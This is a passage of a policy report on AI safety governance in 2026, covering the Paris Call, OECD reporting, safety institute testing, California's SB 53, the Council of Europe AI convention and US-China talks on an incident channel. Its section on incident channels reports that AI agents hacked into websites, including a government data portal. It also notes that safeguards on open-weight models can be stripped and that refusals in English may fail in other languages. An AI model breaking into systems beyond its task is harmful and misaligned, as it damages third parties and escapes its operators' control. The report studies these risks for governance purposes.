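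Companies promised in New Delhi to publish statistics on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Hindi or Swahili, so this testing could also improve safety. But none of the new promises committed a company to stop developing or releasing a model. Within two years, both leading AI powers had come to support the summits, but the newer commitments lacked most of what had made the Seoul texts demanding.

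### The Paris Call of November 2026

Interest in safety revived during 2026. In June the French government, which held the presidency of the G7 group of rich democracies, invited AI executives to its summit in Évian. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports that smaller developers such as France's Mistral, Canada's Cohere and Japan's Sakana AI attended alongside the large American companies. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron held another meeting, with about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, many of them on video, to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

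The official lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, Sakana AI. Those three governments took part in the meeting. Executives from seven companies also attended, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), so some companies signed without attending.

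The absences from the Paris Call matter more than the signatures. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States did not sign, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, though Google and Meta had both signed the Seoul pledge. Amazon and xAI had also signed the Seoul pledge, but the article does not list them among either the signatories or the non-signatories.

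The French presidency presented the text as the first to bring together commitments from AI companies for a coordinated international response. Companies had also made commitments in Seoul, but in a separate document from the governments'. In Paris, governments and companies put their names to the same document, so it is sometimes hard to tell who has promised what. For example, "we" commit to ensure strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. This commitment requires nothing where national authorities have not set or recognised any standards.

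The promises themselves vary in strength:

- **Evaluation.** Developers will support tests of their models by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in line with existing practice. Governments, researchers and developers will also build a common framework for evaluations, and publish results that are not sensitive in a standard format.
- **Incidents.** The signatories recognise the value of sharing timely information on serious cyber incidents and on cases where people lose control of an AI system. They will explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help.
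- **Interruption.** Developers will put in place ways to restrict, pause or shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use.
- **Whistleblowers.** Governments will offer confidential channels through which employees can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation.

The promise on evaluation lets a developer decide that a test is not appropriate. The promise on incidents is even weaker, because it mostly commits the signatories to discuss the matter. The promises on interruption and whistleblowers are firmer, and the interruption promise covers models that a company uses only internally, which the sample commitment does not. But it only requires a developer to have a means of stopping a model, without specifying when the developer must use it. In Seoul, the companies had at least accepted that they would stop at some level of risk.

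Nobody can shut a model down, either, once a company has published its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, because anyone can run a copy. Developers acknowledged in Paris that people can remove the safeguards from such models. They also acknowledged that someone should address this without losing the research benefits of open models, but did not say how.

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas where results are urgent. The Canadian version of the same sentence mentions transparency, incident reporting and risk management but not verification. Neither version sets up a verification body. Libnanews (2026) reported that the French presidency's communiqué contained no timetable or sanctions, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* said it was unclear how anyone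 would enforce the commitments. Stanciuc reported that the French Center for AI Safety, which helps to run the Red Lines campaign, complained that the text lacked means of enforcement.

### Reports to the OECD and tests by national institutes

Two arrangements give outsiders some information about what developers do. The first is a code of conduct that the G7 adopted in October 2023 through its Hiroshima Process. In it, the G7 asks developers to take eleven kinds of action, such as identifying risks before and after release, protecting their models against theft and publishing information on what the models can and cannot do. Any organisation in any country may follow the code.

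The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, collects reports on how companies apply the code. A company fills in a questionnaire about its own practices, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, in 2025. The OECD does not inspect the companies or test their models, and a company that never volunteers for the code does not have to answer. CISAC's *Sommet de Paris 2025 pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a declaration by groups that represent authors and artists, therefore overstates the mechanism when it describes it as a way to verify how far companies comply. The reports are still useful to governments and customers who want to compare practices, and a false answer would be on the public record if a leak or an accident exposed it.

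The other arrangement involves testing. Eleven governments agreed in Seoul that their AI safety institutes would share information and research, Hemmadi reported. This led to what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Some members also have agreements with each other. Canada and Britain arranged for their institutes to exchange staff and for Canada to use British computing resources. Australia has a memorandum with Canada on sharing information about risks and evaluation tools.

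In their first joint exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They measured its general knowledge, its performance in several languages and how often it invented facts about a text it was given. They didn't need Meta's help, because the company had already published the model's weights. Most frontier models are not open in this way, and an institute needs the developer's consent to test one before its release. The American and British institutes obtained consent for models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024. They could advise the two companies on their findings but had no power to delay a release.

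The network is probably the most valuable product of the summits for anyone who wants a stronger agreement later, because a rule requiring independent evaluation needs skilled evaluators and methods that more than one government trusts. But the institutes examine particular models and don't check whether companies keep the Seoul pledges. A company can pass every test it agrees to while ignoring the rest of its safety framework.

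### Whether companies kept their promises

Most of the evidence on compliance with the Seoul pledge comes from outside researchers who read what companies have published. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French organisation that rates AI companies and later supported the Paris Call, assessed the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published. They scored each framework on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where accidents can kill people. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A framework that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52 percent.

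The criteria are strict, and companies in a young industry would struggle to meet standards that older industries developed over decades. The scores also measure the quality of the documents, and a company might act more or less carefully than its framework requires. But some signatories had fallen short on even the easiest part of the pledge, which was to publish a framework, and xAI missed its own deadline for a final version by several months.

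In another study, Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies' public disclosures against promises made to the White House in 2023. The average score was about half the available points, and only 17 percent for protecting model weights against theft. Some of the low scores may reflect sensible secrecy about security rather than broken promises, which an inspector with access to the companies could have checked but the researchers could not.

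In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians wrote to Google accusing it of breaking the Seoul pledge, which asks companies for public transparency and an account of how outsiders take part in testing. Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March and published the first document on its safety tests about three weeks later. The company replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers had examined the model. The pledge sets no deadline for publishing test results and names nobody to settle such disputes.

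A company can also change its promise. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, promising to pause the training of more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. This was the best-known promise of its type and served as an example for the companies that signed in Seoul eight months later. Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that a careful developer that stopped alone would leave frontier development to less careful ones, and it promised regular reports on risk instead.

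This argument has some merit, because a pause by one company does little for safety if another trains an equally dangerous model a few months later. OpenAI had already said in 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. But the Seoul pledge contains no exception for companies whose rivals continue development. If each developer holds back only when the others do, they can all pass a threshold that each considers dangerous without any of them thinking it has acted unreasonably.

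Anthropic changed its policy openly, so outsiders could at least criticise the change. The company faced no penalty. It remained welcome at summits and signed the Paris Call nine months later.

Anthropic's reasoning is similar to that of a government that does not want to be the only one restraining its developers, and it is a good argument for rules that apply to everyone.

### When a pledge becomes law

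Supporters of voluntary pledges argue that a pledge establishes how a responsible company behaves, and that a legislature can then make that behaviour compulsory with less resistance. They do not usually claim that pledges are sufficient. Macron took this view of his own initiatives. Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026) quotes him as saying that France was creating the beginning of regulation for frontier AI and would press for European rules. The French presidency also wanted a separate charter on protecting children from AI, with participants including OpenAI and Anthropic, to inform debates in national parliaments and the EU.

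The best example so far is California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The legislature noted in the act that major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily but that not all of them reported consistently. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and can be fined up to a million dollars for a violation. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the sample commitment. Developers that use the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act also need a safety framework much like the one in the Seoul pledge.

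It is hard to know how much the pledge contributed to either law. The legislators were also reacting to rapid progress in AI and to years of campaigning, and might have acted anyway. But the companies had written frameworks by then, so it was difficult for them to argue that the requirement was impossible. SB 53 also carried over a weakness from the pledge by letting developers revise their frameworks, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons. A company could therefore drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did, without breaking the law.

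Banking has a precedent for turning a voluntary agreement into binding rules. In 1988 central bankers from about a dozen rich countries agreed in Basel how much capital banks should hold against losses. The Basel Accord was not a treaty, but the members wrote it into their national rules, and more than a hundred countries eventually adopted it. The people who negotiated it already supervised banks at home and could require them to comply. The AI safety institutes in the network mostly do research, and would need new powers from their legislatures before they could require AI companies to comply with an agreement.

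Other pledges have not led to lasting legal requirements. The White House commitments of 2023 did not become a federal statute. President Biden's executive order turned part of them into a duty to report test results to the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Pledges can even delay legislation if companies use them to persuade politicians that they are already dealing with the problem.

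### The sample commitment at a summit

A host government could present the sample commitment to willing countries and companies within months, without waiting for ratification. It could build on earlier texts, which contain a weaker version of each clause.

| Clause | Closest existing promise | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation before release | Paris Call: developers support independent evaluation where appropriate | A duty to have every model above the threshold tested, and to do it before release |
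| Incident reports within 72 hours | Paris Call: signatories recognise the value of timely information | A deadline, a definition and an obligation to report |
| No release without evaluation | Seoul pledge: no deployment if risks stay above the company's thresholds | An outside decision on whether the condition is met |

The commitment would apply only to the governments and companies that signed it, and it would not be legally binding. A company can sign a text that its own government rejects, as Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did in Paris, so a summit can reach American developers without the US government's consent. But Google and Meta did not sign, with no obvious consequences, and the companies least willing to have their models tested are the least likely to sign. The signatories would decide the scope, which could include models that companies use only internally but would probably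 exclude military systems.

National institutes could carry out the evaluations, and the network could help them agree on methods. The institutes would depend on developers for access, so a developer could avoid a test by saying its model was not ready, or by offering a version with stronger safeguards than the one it planned to sell. If the signatories agreed in advance, the institutes could report refusals, a modest change that would make broken pledges much easier to see.

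A breach would lead to bad publicity, and possibly to trouble with customers or employees who had taken the promise seriously. In the United States, the authorities can also act against a company that deceives consumers about what it does, which gives a public promise some legal weight until the company announces that it no longer stands by it. Leaving is even easier for a government, which can stop mentioning the text after an election.

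The 72-hour report is again the easiest clause to adopt. Governments that signed the Paris Call could agree on a common form, a list of reportable incidents and an office in each capital that can be reached at night. Without the United States and China, they would still learn from each other's incidents but would miss many of the most important ones. Both countries belong to the G20, and Britain plans to put AI at the centre of its presidency of the group in 2027, Libnanews reported. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, has stressed that states may take different approaches to overseeing models, so the G20 is likely to make more progress on a common procedure for reporting incidents than on a common rule on releases.

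## The Council of Europe's AI convention

In May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states that is separate from the European Union, adopted a binding international treaty on AI. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU, the United States and Britain signed it on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. By late October 2026 too few signatories had ratified it for it to take effect. Even in force, it would not require governments to have frontier models independently tested. Governments could add stricter rules in a protocol, a separate treaty that builds on the convention, but the United States would probably not join.

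### Who has signed and who has ratified

On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database, on Overheid.nl, listed 20 states and the EU as signatories of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. Fifteen of the states are members of the Council of Europe. The others are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had approved ratification by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua.

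The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member state. Its 27 countries are members, but none has signed separately, so the three will probably have to come from the 19 members outside the EU. Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino could supply the missing ratifications, which means the convention could take effect without being ratified by any country that has a frontier developer. A waiting period of at least three months follows the last required ratification, so even if the missing ones all arrived in December 2026, the convention would not take effect before April 2027.

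The delay is partly due to the ordinary work of ratifying a treaty. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business newspaper Portfolio, suggests that some governments may also be wary of what happens after the convention enters into force. Its parties will then start meeting to interpret it, and governments that regard AI as a matter of industrial policy and national security may not want others to limit their choices. The EU had less reason to worry about such limits because it had already passed the AI Act.

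China did not help draft the convention and can join only by invitation after it takes effect, if all existing parties agree. The preamble refers to cooperation with states "that share the same values", so an invitation is unlikely.

### What governments have to do

The convention (Council of Europe, 2024) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. This definition includes frontier models but does not single them out, and the convention sets no threshold for computation or capability.

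Article 4 requires each party to take measures to ensure that the development and use of AI are consistent with its human rights obligations. Article 5, on democracy and the rule of law, is weaker because it requires only measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions, including the independence of judges. Articles 7 to 13 add principles such as transparency, privacy and reliability. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must also be able to complain to an authority and to get enough information to challenge a decision.

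Article 16, on risk, matters most for frontier AI. Governments must adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must include monitoring, documentation and, "where appropriate", testing before a system's first use and after significant changes. A government must also assess whether it needs to ban or suspend uses it considers incompatible with human rights, but it can decide to do nothing.

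A model that helps terrorists make a biological weapon threatens the right to life, so a government could treat that danger as a risk under Article 16. But the article does not mention such dangers, and another government could apply it mainly to discrimination and surveillance without obviously breaching it.

Three exclusions narrow the scope further. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence. It also does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The research exclusion could leave out a model that a company is still training.

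### The choice on private companies

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, including frontier developers in most of their work, Article 3 requires each party only to "address risks and impacts" in keeping with the convention's purpose. Each party declares whether it will do this by applying the convention's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures".

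The declarations so far differ in how much they commit a party to do. Norway will apply the principles and obligations to companies. The EU will do the same through the AI Act, for companies that sell or use AI systems in the EU. Ukraine chose to take other appropriate measures instead, but did not specify any. A party can change its declaration at any time, so a government that found the full obligations too demanding could loosen its commitment without leaving the treaty.

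The drafting process helps explain this arrangement. Work began with a feasibility study in 2019, and a committee negotiated the text from 2022. According to the Council of Europe, all 46 of its members took part, along with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel, Mexico and Australia. Stoyanova argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that this setting influenced how the treaty covers public authorities and private actors.

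Press reports from the talks said the United States wanted the convention to cover only public bodies unless a party chose to include companies, and that Canada, Israel and Britain were sympathetic. The European Commission wanted companies included. The final text gives every party some duty concerning companies but lets each decide how to carry it out. The United States might not have signed a treaty with a stricter rule. Its signature has meant little so far, since the present US government rejects global governance of AI and is unlikely to ratify.

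Safety also became less prominent in the preamble. A negotiating draft of December 2023 had alternative paragraphs calling for safe design or for "technical robustness and safety", whereas the final version refers to the "trustworthiness" of AI systems. The change has little legal effect, because a preamble does not create duties, but it can influence how governments read the articles.

### Reports, disputes and withdrawal

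Each party must set up or name at least one independent body to oversee compliance at home, with the powers and resources it needs. The parties also meet in a Conference of the Parties. Each party must report to the Conference on what it has done about public bodies and private companies, first within two years of joining and then periodically. The Conference can discuss problems, make recommendations and help to settle disputes, but it cannot inspect companies or fine governments.

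A government can therefore describe its own performance favourably, and the others may have no independent evidence to check its account against. But the Conference decides the format and process for the reports, so it could ask for details of particular tests or invite outside experts to comment. That would make the reporting process more like the peer reviews of the Financial Action Task Force.

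Article 29 requires parties in a dispute to seek a settlement through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. No court or panel has automatic jurisdiction. The European Court of Human Rights, which is part of the Council of Europe, rules on a different treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights. A person may be able to bring a case there if a government's use of AI violates their rights, but one government could not use the AI convention to sue another for failing to test a model.

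A party can easily withdraw from the convention by giving notice, and it does not have to state a reason. The withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed, so a government that gave notice on 10 January would no longer be bound from 1 May.

### Are the duties too general?

Critics objected to the convention's flexibility from the beginning. Commentators complained in 2024 of loopholes and a lack of enforcement, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* called the provision on companies a "get-out clause for the private sector". Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, sees the flexible, technology-neutral design as a strength but expects the exemption of most private-sector activity to limit the convention's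 effect. "Exemption" is a little strong, since governments must still address the risks from companies, though they can do so in very different ways.

Doughty Street Chambers' *The Artificial Intelligence Framework Convention* makes the related criticism that the convention's language mostly encourages and promotes, and seldom creates precise legal rights. This makes a breach hard to prove. If a government decides that testing a certain model is not "appropriate", other governments have little basis in the text for disputing that decision.

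The legal scholar Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", according to Portfolio. He means that it has the form of a binding treaty but for now works mainly as a signal, because governments that sign it gain a reputation for supporting human rights without having to change their laws immediately. The EU's ratification fits this description fairly well, since the EU is relying on laws it already had. The convention could still make it harder for the EU to repeal those laws, although it would also allow much weaker ones.

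Supporters of framework treaties reply that a treaty can begin with general duties and a regular meeting, and the parties can agree on stricter rules later, once they know more and trust each other more. The ozone treaties are the standard example. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments promised to cooperate on research into the ozone layer but accepted no limits on the chemicals that damage it. Two years later they adopted the Montreal Protocol, which set a timetable for cutting production of these chemicals. If the protocol's parties cannot reach consensus on speeding up the cuts, they can do so by a two-thirds vote. The new timetable binds even those that voted against it and needs no further ratification.

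The same method worked less well for climate change. The framework convention of 1992 led to the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set binding targets for rich countries. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and Canada later withdrew. In the ozone talks, the United States, a leading producer of the chemicals involved, had pressed for deep cuts. A framework saves time when the main producers want stricter rules, but it probably does little to persuade them if they don't.

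The Council of Europe has quickly added a strict rule to a general treaty before. It opened a convention on biomedicine for signature in April 1997, two months after scientists in Scotland announced the cloning of a sheep. By January 1998 it had added a protocol that prohibits cloning human beings. But Britain and Germany, both important centres of biomedical research, have signed neither text.

### Whether governments could add a protocol on frontier models

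A protocol on frontier models would be legally possible. The AI convention's preamble allows for "further instruments to address specific issues", and Article 23 lets the Conference consider additions. The convention doesn't set a procedure for adopting them, so the Council of Europe's usual one would apply. A committee of government experts would negotiate a draft, and the Committee of Ministers, which represents the 46 member states, could adopt it by a two-thirds majority. The United States has no vote there, so it could not block the protocol, but it would not be bound by it either.

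Governments could also amend the convention, but an amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it. A protocol needs only as many ratifications as its text requires, and applies only to the states that join. The United States, for example, ratified the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime but did not join a protocol on racist material online, which conflicted with its protection of free speech.

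Researchers have proposed new framework conventions for advanced AI. Scholefield and colleagues describe a 2024 proposal by Cass-Beggs and others that would allow only a joint international laboratory to develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk. Nobody could develop models above a second, higher level until adequate controls existed. Villalobos and Maas have examined the prospects for a framework convention on AI.

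The European Parliament approved the EU's ratification of the existing convention. It has also called for an international agreement, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, on technologies that affect global security. It did so in a resolution on AI in EU institutions and democracy, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*.

A new convention could include China and concentrate on severe risks from the start. A protocol to the Council of Europe's convention would save the work of creating a secretariat and a conference of the parties, but it would be tied to a treaty written mainly to protect human rights and would depend on that treaty taking effect.

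### The sample commitment under the convention and under a protocol

The convention currently contains a weak version of each clause. Governments must require testing before first use where appropriate, but the tester need not be independent, and a party that has chosen "other appropriate measures" for companies need not apply this rule to private developers. Governments must also exchange relevant information on AI's effects "as appropriate", with no deadline. They must consider bans on certain uses, but the convention does not prohibit the release of an untested system. Article 22 allows parties to go further than the convention, so a government could put all three clauses into its own law and report this to the Conference, but other parties would have no duty to do the same.

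A protocol to the convention could contain the sample commitment word for word. It would have to remove the choice that the convention gives parties on private companies. It would also have to state that the rules apply to models still in development, because the convention's exclusion for research might otherwise cover an evaluation before release. The protocol could also borrow the Montreal Protocol's voting rule, so that the parties could change the threshold of 10^26 operations without ratifying a new text each time.

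| | Convention as it stands | Protocol on frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | The states that ratify it and the EU, once it is in force | Only the parties that also ratify the protocol |
| What does it cover? | AI that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but not defence | Models above the threshold, including those in development |
| Who checks? | National bodies, and a Conference that receives governments' own reports | The same bodies, or inspectors if the parties create them |
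| What follows a breach? | Recommendations and negotiation | The same, unless the parties agree on penalties |
| How does a party leave? | By giving a little over three months' notice | On the protocol's own terms, which could require longer notice |

The Council of Europe already carries out inspections. Under its 1987 convention against torture, an independent committee visits prisons and police stations, and governments have to let its members in. If a government refuses to cooperate, the committee can say so publicly. A similar committee could visit AI developers in the countries that joined, such as Google DeepMind in London if Britain took part, but it would have no right to visit a laboratory in California.

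The governments that signed the Paris Call are the most likely to join a protocol. Several of them, including Britain, Canada, Japan and Norway, have already signed the convention. Protocol members could require evaluations of models that American companies release in their markets, but they could not stop a release in the United States.

The Convention on Cybercrime offers a practical model for the 72-hour report. Each of its parties, including the United States and Japan, must keep a contact point open day and night to help the others with urgent investigations. A protocol could require the same for serious AI incidents, so that those offices could pass a report to their counterparts abroad within hours of receiving it.

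## The United States and China

An agreement between the United States and China could cover the laboratories that a Council of Europe protocol would not. In 2026 the two countries began to discuss AI as part of their trade diplomacy, with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng handling both tariffs and AI. By the end of November the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, and Bessent had described an understanding on military AI. The two governments had not announced any rule on how companies test or release their models.

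### From Washington to Shenzhen

Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that chip export controls stayed out of the talks and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted. US and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva to discuss AI risks in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president, although Roytburg (2026) described the September exchange as the first AI dialogue between the two countries in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

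President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, the two countries established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a communication channel for incidents. China's foreign ministry described both results in similar terms, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Each government wrote its own account, and the two used different names for the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", while the Chinese ministry continued to call it AI.

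In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the channel would let each country quickly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report. He also expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. But days before the leaders met again, Daily Sabah's *Chip tensions loom over Trump-Xi summit amid AI safety push* reported that the channel was not yet working. Several people familiar with the discussions confirmed this but did not explain the delay. Until then, the two sides had communicated largely through direct contact between senior officials.

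Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua's Korean-language report adds that Trump wanted closer cooperation on farm goods, energy and "SI". Neither report mentions the incident channel. The White House had not released its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reviewed the meeting, so the American version comes mostly from interviews and a press conference.

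| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue (September) | Agreed, with the next exchange by November | Agreed, with the next exchange in November |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
| Human control (November) | People must be involved in major military decisions | AI must always remain under human control |
| Guardrails (November) | The two leaders will set some jointly | Not mentioned |

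### The "minimum guardrails"

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the phrase comes from Trump, who told NBC on the day of the meeting that it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails. He added that he and Xi had not gone into what "minimum" meant. His exact words are uncertain. The article converts dollar figures into yen, so the quotation may have been translated into Japanese and back.

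At the White House the next day, Trump said that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not explain what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump also told Fox News that both leaders wanted moderate regulation for safety, CNA reported. These remarks suggest that Trump is newly willing to negotiate, but they are not a commitment, and neither government has published a text.

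Trump and Xi issued one written declaration on security that day, at a separate summit with President Vladimir Putin of Russia. About a week earlier, officials from the three countries had been discussing the role of AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons, according to Zerkalo.az, which cited the South China Morning Post. But the final text, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. In it, the leaders promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, where the subject could come up again.

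### The understanding on military decisions

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports two versions of the promise. One is that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other is that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The second would leave out smaller operations, such as a drone choosing and attacking a single target.

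"Involved" is also open to interpretation. It could describe a general who orders an offensive and lets software pick the targets, or an officer who approves every strike. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work. Checking compliance would be hard even with an agreed definition, because software that assists a commander looks much the same from outside as software that replaces one.

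In Peru in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The 2026 understanding covers far more military activity, but only one government has described it. Xi's general call for human control is consistent with Bessent's description but does not confirm it.

### How an incident channel works

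A country could use an incident channel to warn the other to protect its computers, or to reassure it that an apparent attack was an accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, is mainly interested in reassurance. OpenAI has acknowledged that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online, hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. LaRoche thought it unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that a similar intrusion by American AI agents into sensitive Chinese infrastructure was not a deliberate attack.

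A working channel would involve roughly these steps:

1. A developer or government agency discovers an incident. If the developer finds it first, it needs to tell its government quickly.
2. Officials decide whether the incident meets the agreed definition.
3. A named contact sends the other government a message explaining what happened, which systems it may affect, whether it is still going on and what the sender is doing about it.
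4. The contact on the other side confirms receipt and alerts the people who can protect networks or advise the country's leader.
5. The two offices exchange questions and updates until the incident is over.

The contacts need deputies, someone on duty at night and an agreed way to confirm that a message is genuine. Stephen Wu, an investor, told the news agency AFP that the real questions were who the contacts at each end would be and what would count as an incident. Incidents might be the theft of a model, a break-in that used AI or a market crash.

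Bessent's description refers to incidents with a country's own models, which would leave some cases unclear. In October 2026 researchers reported that a group of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent had been seeking information from a map app. Tencent replied that the activity came from its evaluations of other companies' models, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). If one of those models were American, each government could reasonably expect the other to report the incident. It would be simpler to make each government responsible for reporting incidents that involve developers or computers on its territory, whoever made the model.

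The channel also needs a time limit for sending warnings. Without one, a government could wait until it had finished its own investigation, and by then a warning might be useless.

The best-known precedent is the direct link between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis, official messages had taken hours to arrive, and eight months later, in June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up the link. The agreement specified the cable route, a backup radio circuit and the equipment each side would provide. It also required each government to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader. The link carried text rather than speech, to reduce misunderstandings, and operators tested it constantly. During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, President Lyndon Johnson used it to explain that American aircraft were flying to help a damaged American ship, not to join the fighting.

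The 1963 hotline agreement did not require the United States and the Soviet Union to report any particular events. They added that requirement in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of nuclear war. The United States and China could also start with a reliable connection and define the incidents later. Defining them would be harder than it was for nuclear weapons, which governments controlled. Private companies run most frontier models, and an AI incident may look like an ordinary software fault for days.

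A line is also useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Using the line for routine test messages and small incidents could help build that habit. In September the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Officials could use the same procedures for the military and AI channels.

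Even a message sent quickly would not prove that an incident was an accident, since a government that had ordered an attack could send the same message. The recipient would need technical evidence, such as records of what the agents did, but the sender may not want to reveal how its systems work. Companies may also hide incidents from their own governments. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Chinese laboratories are afraid to reveal anything that might hurt their reputation. American laboratories have disclosed several incidents publicly, so Washington would probably learn more from the channel than Beijing would.

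### Trump's and Xi's positions

Trump objects to global rules and to a deliberate slowdown. He told the Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, CNA reported. In September he said that his country would not slow down. He estimated the American lead over China at a year or more and did not want to lose it by opening American technology to China. These objections do not rule out guardrails that he negotiates with Xi alone, since the United States could refuse any term it disliked and smaller countries could not outvote it. He told CBS News in November that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind.

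Xi wants the two governments to coordinate more. During the summer he also called for domestic controls on AI: laws and regulations, technical monitoring, and early warning and emergency response systems, according to Khaleej Times. At the White House in September, he repeated his call for safeguards, The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported. China has not said which of these measures it would let another country check.

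Each side has a reason to suspect the other's motives. Trump believes that the Chinese "want to stop our progress" because they are behind. A slowdown would help whichever country is behind, but its government can also sincerely worry about accidents. China has complex rules on the use of AI, and some Chinese companies deliberately limit their models' hacking abilities, so Trump is wrong to claim that the country has no guardrails except that whatever Xi says goes. Bessent argues instead that a technological lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks.

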